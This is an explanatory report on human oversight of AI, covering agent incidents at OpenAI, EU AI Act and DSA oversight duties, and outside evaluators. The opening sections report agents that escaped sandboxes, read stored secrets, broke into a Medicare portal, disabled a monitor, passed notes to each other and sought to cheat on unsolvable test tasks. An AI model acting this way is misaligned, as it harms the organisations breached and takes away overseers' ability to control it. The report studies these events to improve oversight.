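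### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted that night.

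OpenAI's timeline doesn't separate the time before someone opened the alert from the time spent investigating it. If the alert went unread until the morning shift, the company needed people on duty at night. If someone read it at 12:10 and spent five hours working out what it meant, that person needed either better evidence or permission to stop the tests before investigating.

Judging by the dates, night and weekend cover seems to matter. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, as did an escape on 20 September. This may be a coincidence, but agents keep working at weekends, when most offices are nearly empty.

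OpenAI took much longer to stop everything than to stop the first tests. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work on the research model and its close relatives, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Responders with full authority to stop a model also need an accurate list of where it is running.

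### The Medicare portal: slow to discover, slow to tell

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked a single agent to look up spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. When the agent couldn't get the data, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the break-in to 18 June. It was already early morning on 19 June in Australia.

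Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days |
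| Someone at the agency sees the email | 10 September | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 10 September | 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI was slow to detect the breach because it had so many agent runs to check. It found the breach in a review of billions of past runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack and might not have begun otherwise. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. That is about $180 million a year, over twice the estimated wages for a full ChatGPT review team.

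People alone couldn't do this work, because even if only a millionth of the data were text worth reading, it would take about 370 people a year to read. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI then took 29 days to write to Services Australia. Scale doesn't explain the delay, because OpenAI's staff knew about the breach and could have told the agency by email or phone. They eventually wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, which the agency's security team checked once a day.

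At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to warn people even when the information is partial. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

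Checking first has some merit, because an agency that receives many vague and mostly mistaken warnings may stop reading them carefully. But OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short notice giving the date and the portal's name and promising more details. The agency could then have searched its own logs and closed the hole while OpenAI continued its review. Another attacker could have used the same weakness during those 29 days.

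The wait seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome the law.

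### A new rule for alerts

Before July, OpenAI had software that read its models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The company used it mainly on agents that wrote code internally, and much less on research tests such as ExploitGym. It is now extending the software to all work in which a model can use tools. The software checks the notes, the actions and their order for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security.

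OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system that stops a test when nobody answers the page.

The rule for doubtful cases may matter more than the additional monitoring. On 27 June, staff let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, they would need to show that the alert was false to continue. On 19 July, the rule would have required staff to pause the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

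Such a rule causes unnecessary pauses. Suppose the monitors page staff 20 times a week and one alert is real. If staff can clear 15 of the 19 false alarms in time, they pause five experiments, four of them needlessly. A paused experiment loses only some hours of computing, while a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI wrongly reports to the police may suffer lasting harm. The company can therefore reasonably stop an agent on much weaker evidence than it needs to report a person.

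OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it ran this check, and METR's investigation didn't cover it. Paging the team also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agents, as the decision on 27 June showed.

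### Training pauses and the September escape

OpenAI's managers also paused work. On 20 July the company shut down the service that ran agents' code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI says its staff then examined each research project separately before letting it resume, at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

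In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. OpenAI presents the pause as proof that it will slow down when it can't make a system safe enough, but notes that some research continued.

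The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before people intervened. If so, detection had improved greatly since June, but the response still took about twice as long as the new rule allows, even with the full half hour for notification.

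OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October. California puts the pause at five days rather than 11, probably because it counts from OpenAI's announcement on 25 September instead of the escape on 20 September.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, although the company had tightened its security twice since July. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), resumed training with internet access blocked. An ordinary week of training probably wouldn't have revealed these flaws. A pause can't stop an attack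 in progress, but it gives people time to look for escape routes before an agent finds them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that it had added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response team, and that every large developer faces such risks.

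Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

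Halting the evaluations removes that risk while the halt lasts, but Anthropic also learns less about what its models can do. The 150 engineers moved to security work can make the next tests safer, but they are not necessarily all monitoring alerts.

### More people on watch, or automatic stops?

The July attack left more time to react than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. Agents regained access to the internet about three days before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. A person who noticed this on the first day could have called a meeting and still prevented the attack.

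The later stages were faster. Once agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain control across several groups of servers. On 19 July they read OpenAI's secrets less than three hours after the alert. That was enough time for people on duty to act, but not for people who first saw the alert in the morning. As agents get faster, people will probably have even less time to respond, which favours automatic stops.

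An automatic stop also takes effect even when someone has a reassuring explanation, such as that the activity is part of the test. But somebody has to define in advance what triggers it. OpenAI's engineers could have written a rule that any contact between isolated agents ends the run. They would first have had to anticipate that agents might leave each other notes, and then find every place where an agent could leave one.

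Stronger containment would be better than both, because nobody has to catch an agent that can't get out. But containment has been unreliable so far. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The monitors that would trigger a stop can fail too. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reports that agents switched off one of OpenAI's monitors. METR and Redwood also found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weakness, but neither group has verified the fix. If the same agents can disable both the monitor and the automatic stop, someone outside the system needs to notice that alerts are no longer arriving.

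A few people with a wider view would probably have helped more than additional people watching transcripts. One of them could have compared the late May message board with the 27 June alert, or telephoned Canberra in August. Another could have checked the test before it ran. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by an OpenAI model, and METR reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 30 to 40% to be impossible. Agents with hopeless tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from those 198. Removing these tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to break out.

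A laboratory should therefore have software stop a suspicious run immediately and have people decide whether it may continue. The decision to restart is then as important as the decision to stop. An automatic stop on 27 June would have halted the agents, but the on-call staff who saw no reason to end the run could have started it again within the hour. OpenAI now plans to specify who must approve a restart, and that person should be someone who doesn't need the test results to meet a deadline.

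## What European Union law requires of human oversight

OpenAI wrote its own rules for pausing agents and can change them. Two European Union laws leave companies less choice. The AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online services moderate their users, including how far they may rely on software to handle complaints.

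### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and the provider must still make the system accurate.

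How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, how independently it acts and where people use it. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that sells exam-marking software could design the software to withhold each grade until a teacher confirms it, or instruct schools to have a teacher re-mark one script in ten.

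The European Commission's page *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do. The table applies this list to the exam software.

| Overseers must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions | The teacher knows that the software is poor at marking diagrams, and notices when a whole class gets the same grade |
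| Stay aware of automation bias | The teacher knows that people tend to accept a suggested grade too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | The teacher knows that "80%" is the software's confidence in the grade, not the pupil's score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The teacher changes a fail to a pass, even after the results have gone out |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The school halts the marking halfway without losing scripts or publishing half the grades |

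Switching off the power does not always leave a system in a safe state. A surgical robot that goes limp in the middle of an incision puts the patient in more danger than before.

The provider only has to enable overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". If a teacher can change any grade but never reads an exam script, the provider may still have complied. The rule on automation bias is similarly weak, because being aware of the bias may not be enough to avoid it. ChatGPT's errors misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

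European Union law requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that searches a crowd for particular people. A stadium that uses it to find banned fans may not turn away someone the system identifies until at least two competent, trained people with the authority to decide have separately confirmed the match. If each of them wrongly confirms one in ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about one in 100. If the second person can see the first one's answer, the figure could be close to one in ten.

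EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match there can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

### The people whom an organisation assigns

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must choose the people who oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes, provided it follows the provider's instructions.

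These requirements overlap with the five conditions for real oversight. Article 26 requires authority, as well as competence and training, which amount to expertise. Article 14 covers some of the evidence, because overseers must be able to interpret the output. Neither article mentions time. "Support" could include enough time for each case and protection for someone who stops the system unnecessarily, but an employer could also claim that a telephone helpline counts as support.

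Deployers also have to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as some medical devices do. Annex I of the act lists the relevant product laws. A system can also be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, these areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system used in one of these areas can be exempt from the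 high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm.

A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* explains that authorities would judge that purpose from the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, a recruiter who pastes CVs into it doesn't make the whole product a hiring system. But if OpenAI advertised it for ranking applicants, that use would count in the classification.

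Content moderation isn't on the Annex III list, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover OpenAI's threat classifier or Meta's moderation models, even though a mistake by OpenAI's classifier could contribute to a police visit. Article 14 might well cover an AI system that police used to assess how dangerous a reported user was.

A company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026), under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". This partly answers Ben Green's worry that oversight rules make bad software easier to buy. A welfare office that promised to have caseworkers check every fraud accusation would still need software that met the AI Act's other requirements.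 The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

The oversight duties have not started. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

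The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and these duties will not apply to anyone until more than six years after that. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling about every 3.6 months, the rate METR gives, it would grow about 20-fold during the 16-month postponement alone. The wording of Article 14 may still suit much more capable models, though, because the people overseeing them will still need to understand, overrule and stop them.

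To address sexual images like those Grok produced, the same regulation bans certain AI systems rather than requiring more reviewers. From December 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that is meant to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. But it applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures Grok made.

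### Screening job applicants

Software that filters applications or evaluates candidates is on the Annex III list. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), such a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 10,000 job applications a year. It buys software that scores them, and store managers interview the 2,000 highest-scoring applicants. From December 2027, the chain would have to do the following.

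- Assign overseers who know what the jobs involve and can put a low-scoring applicant back on the list.
- Train them in what the score means, which applicants the software tends to misjudge, and how automation bias works.
- Keep the logs that the software generates for at least six months, if the chain controls them.
- Monitor the software, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents.
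- Make sure that any data it controls are relevant and representative, for example by not feeding the tool application forms from only one region.
- Tell applicants that it uses the software. If it also uses the software to choose whom to promote, it must first inform the affected staff and their representatives.

This would not take much staff time. Reading all 8,000 low-scoring applications at three minutes each would take 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. Reading a random tenth would take 40 hours. The act doesn't specify which option to use, although the provider's instructions might. In practice the chain would need at least two trained people, because one will sometimes be ill or on holiday.

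The overseers must look at the low scores to find applicants whom the software wrongly rejected. Store managers see only the 2,000 applicants it scored highly, so they could notice a poor candidate but not a good one among the 8,000 it rejected. If the chain made store managers the overseers and gave them nothing else to read, they would have authority over hiring but no way to discover the more harmful mistakes.

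The chain should also record when its overseers overrule the software and why, because a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would then have a much better chance of getting an explanation. Article 26 requires the chain to keep the system's own logs but doesn't mention notes on overseers' decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, advises deployers to have evidence of how they use, monitor, log and escalate problems with each system.

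The July regulation relaxed a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with any AI system understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the competence and training required by Article 26.

A public employer, such as a city council, that used the same software would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Most private employers are exempt. The assessment must describe how the organisation carries out human oversight (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*). The Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

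An employer can take on the provider's duties by accident. If someone in the personnel department uses a general AI tool to build an agent that sifts CVs, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to design the agent so that people can oversee it, and few supermarkets, for example, have the engineers to do this. Buying a finished product would usually be safer. In either case, national law may be stricter, because the act lets member states give workers more protection.

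### Moderation under the Digital Services Act

The DSA covers more of the moderation in the earlier cases, but its rules depend on the type of service. The broadest category is the intermediary service, which carries or stores other people's information. A hosting service stores information at a user's request. An online platform, such as Instagram, is a hosting service that also spreads information to the public. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have additional duties once the Commission designates them.

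The table shows which services each rule covers, and what follows for ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated only as a search engine.

| Rule in the DSA | Services covered | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on moderation at least once a year (Article 15) | All but the smallest intermediary services | Yes, and every six months after designation |
| Give reasons for removing content or closing an account (Article 17) | Hosting services | Only if it counts as a hosting service |
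| Report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety (Article 18) | Hosting services | Only if it counts as a hosting service |
| Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, except small ones | Probably not for private chats |
| Publish moderation staff by language (Article 42) | Very large online platforms | No, not as a search engine |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from January 2027 |

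The reports under Article 15 must describe how a company uses automated tools, with indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. They must also cover the training and assistance the company gives its moderators.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This is less than the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants, because a person doesn't necessarily have to decide each appeal. If a model drafts 1,000 decisions and one employee approves them all in an eight-hour shift, each gets less than 30 seconds. A company might call that supervision, but the employee would have little chance of noticing that a deleted video was evidence of a war crime.

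Under Article 42, the very large platforms must publish how many people moderate in each official EU language, and their qualifications, training and support. X published its 2023 moderator figures under this duty. The platforms must also report the accuracy of their automated tools by language. These accuracy figures should supply some of the information missing from Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes, but not a comparison with human reviewers or figures for Arabic or Kiswahili, which aren't official EU languages.

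Search engines must publish the general report every six months, but only platforms must break down their staff and accuracy by language. The exemption makes some sense for a traditional search engine, which has no users' posts to moderate, but less for a chatbot whose staff read private conversations in dozens of languages.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

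From then on, OpenAI must assess the service's risks every year and before launching any feature likely to affect them critically, according to Slaughter and May. These include risks to public security, children and mental health, and OpenAI must take reasonable measures to reduce them. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that an independent auditor will check compliance every year, and that OpenAI needs a compliance team separate from its other operations. Breaches can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

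It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations don't involve a search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used web search for 46% of queries.

The man's complaints to ChatGPT on the first three evenings required no web search, but ChatGPT may have searched the web to answer his last question, about his former manager's car park. If the duties covered only search, OpenAI would have to consider the risk of answering that question but not the earlier complaints that made it alarming.

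Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could also be covered, because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems". But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, so it may treat the chat function as separate here too. The Commission, or eventually a court, will have to settle this.

If the wider reading prevails, the Commission could examine OpenAI's reviewers even though the company does not have to publish how many it has for each language. Under the DSA, a company may have to change its moderation resources to reduce a risk. A shortage of Polish-speaking reviewers could then count as a failure to deal with threats from Polish-speaking users.

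Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that ChatGPT is also a hosting service because it stores what users type, and that it resembles an online platform because users can build custom versions of the chatbot. If they are right, OpenAI would have to tell banned users in the EU why they were banned. A user who appealed over a custom chatbot published for others would also have a good case for human supervision of the decision, though the case would be weaker for a private chat. OpenAI's 2024 report says that a person already reads every appeal, but the company could stop doing this if no law required it.

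The duty to report crimes would matter most. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that gives reason to suspect a likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. A user who wrote for weeks about killing people but gave no date might fall short of OpenAI's referral threshold and still raise such a suspicion. OpenAI could therefore have to report some people in France whom it wouldn't report in Canada.

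### Can an authority tell whether oversight works?

Critics argue that oversight rules only put someone's name on a form. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes that this person needs "a real job". Under the AI Act, an authority can partly check this by asking the supermarket chain who its overseers are, what training they had and whether they can change a decision.

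An inspector can sometimes tell from logs that an overseer is doing nothing. Someone who approved 8,000 rejections in two hours spent less than a second on each, on average. But if each approval took three minutes, the inspector still couldn't tell whether the overseer was reading carefully or had just left the page open. The inspector would also need to know how many good applicants the software had rejected and how many of those rejections the overseer reversed.

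The act requires no such number. It requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a court might one day decide that an overseer who misses nearly every error isn't effective. Yorke found that EU rules place substantial testing duties on providers but let them make important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system, without an outside examiner.

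A technical standard could fill part of this gap. Standards are voluntary, but if the Commission officially recognises one under the act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies have drafted one on human oversight. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes sections on how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they have too much to do, and how to test for automation bias. Another section covers cases where no person could intervene in real time, which would be useful for fast-moving agents.

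The draft came out on 7 August 2026, and DIN, the German standards institute, took comments until 7 October. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that another draft standard, on the logs that systems must keep, reached the same stage that spring. The logging standard may matter as much to an inspector, because nobody can check how long an overseer spent on a case if the system never recorded it.

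BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the oversight standard as primarily for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. A provider might therefore test for automation bias with 40 rested volunteers, while the deployer's overseer reads applications at the end of a Friday shift. Good test results don't guarantee good oversight under those working conditions. The Commission could address this in its planned guidelines on deployers' duties, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists among its work for 2026.

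For example, the guidelines could recommend that deployers plant test cases. The supermarket chain could ask experienced managers to pick 50 strong applications that the software had scored low, mix them with the others, and count how many of the 50 scores its overseers corrected. At three minutes each, the overseers would need two and a half hours to read the 50 applications. An authority that received the results from every large employer could compare them and visit the employers whose overseers corrected almost none of the scores.

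An employer might choose easy test cases, though, or warn its overseers in advance, so an inspector would sometimes have to supply the cases. Preparing them takes people who understand both hiring and software. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has urged governments to give the authorities enough money, staff and technical support to oversee the use of AI.

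## Outside inspectors: embedded evaluators, auditors and public agencies

Because a company's own reviewers work for the organisation they may have to criticise, nonprofit researchers, commercial auditors and government officials have begun to examine AI companies from outside. How much they can achieve depends on who chose them, what they are allowed to see, and whether anything happens when they find a problem.

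### Why a company's own reviewers may not be enough

An employee who warns that a model isn't ready may be asking the company to give up revenue. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An employee who owned shares could lose money if their warning discouraged buyers. Many would still give the warning, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

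The company also controls the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are consistent, but someone who read only the public one would hardly guess how close the estimate was to two.

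METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed two risk reports that Anthropic had published and found weaknesses in both. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, is more critical. It finds that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, partly because its survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk.

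Employees may also be afraid to talk to outsiders. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

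Finally, executives can overrule reviewers who are right. They decide whether to release a model, just as OpenAI's leaders reportedly decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Executives can overrule outside reviewers too, unless someone gives those reviewers power over the decision.

### Six METR researchers inside Anthropic

Companies had let outsiders test their models for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports giving early versions of its o3 model to the American and British government institutes and to independent laboratories, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for such tests. But testers with access only to the model couldn't have discovered that on-call staff at OpenAI looked at an alert on 27 June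 and let the experiment continue.

The company could also control what testers published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, where they can examine its training, monitoring and decisions as well as its finished models. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

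METR's embedded team has six people. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees are allowed to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

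METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level where evaluators see less than METR but can publish without approval.

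METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for competitors could leak the design, though Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share design details when they really matter.

If a reviewer at Anthropic read a Claude user's threats and wrongly dismissed them, METR couldn't read the conversation and reach its own view, because customer data is excluded. Embedded evaluators may therefore become good at checking how a company controls its agents but learn very little about how it handles dangerous users. The company could narrow this gap by giving evaluators invented conversations that its staff had already judged, or real ones from users who had consented.

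Six people also have little time to examine such a large company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If each of the six read for 30 hours a week, together they would get through fewer than two agent transcripts a week as long as those from the Hugging Face attack. They have to choose a few questions and use software for much of the reading, as METR did in its investigation of that attack.

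### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI took longer and has offered less. It signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi describes the agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
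| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to records of that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

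These are useful investigations by capable groups, but the evaluators have far less access than employees. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four groups is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. All three researchers OpenAI fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as a first phase and as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the American government.

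Apollo's terms show that a restriction on publishing can matter as much as one on access. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored three alerts, and no log of the alerts survives. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

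OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found, of which the public saw a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

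### What a reader can check after redactions

METR's investigation of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November, shows both the benefits of access and the limits that redaction imposes. The investigation was separate from the embedded team and began before that team started. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores.

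METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

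METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't fully check how METR settled on "around twice", and have to trust its judgment on the points where even researchers with the data were uncertain.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy, but the company does have such an interest, which makes the argument very convenient.

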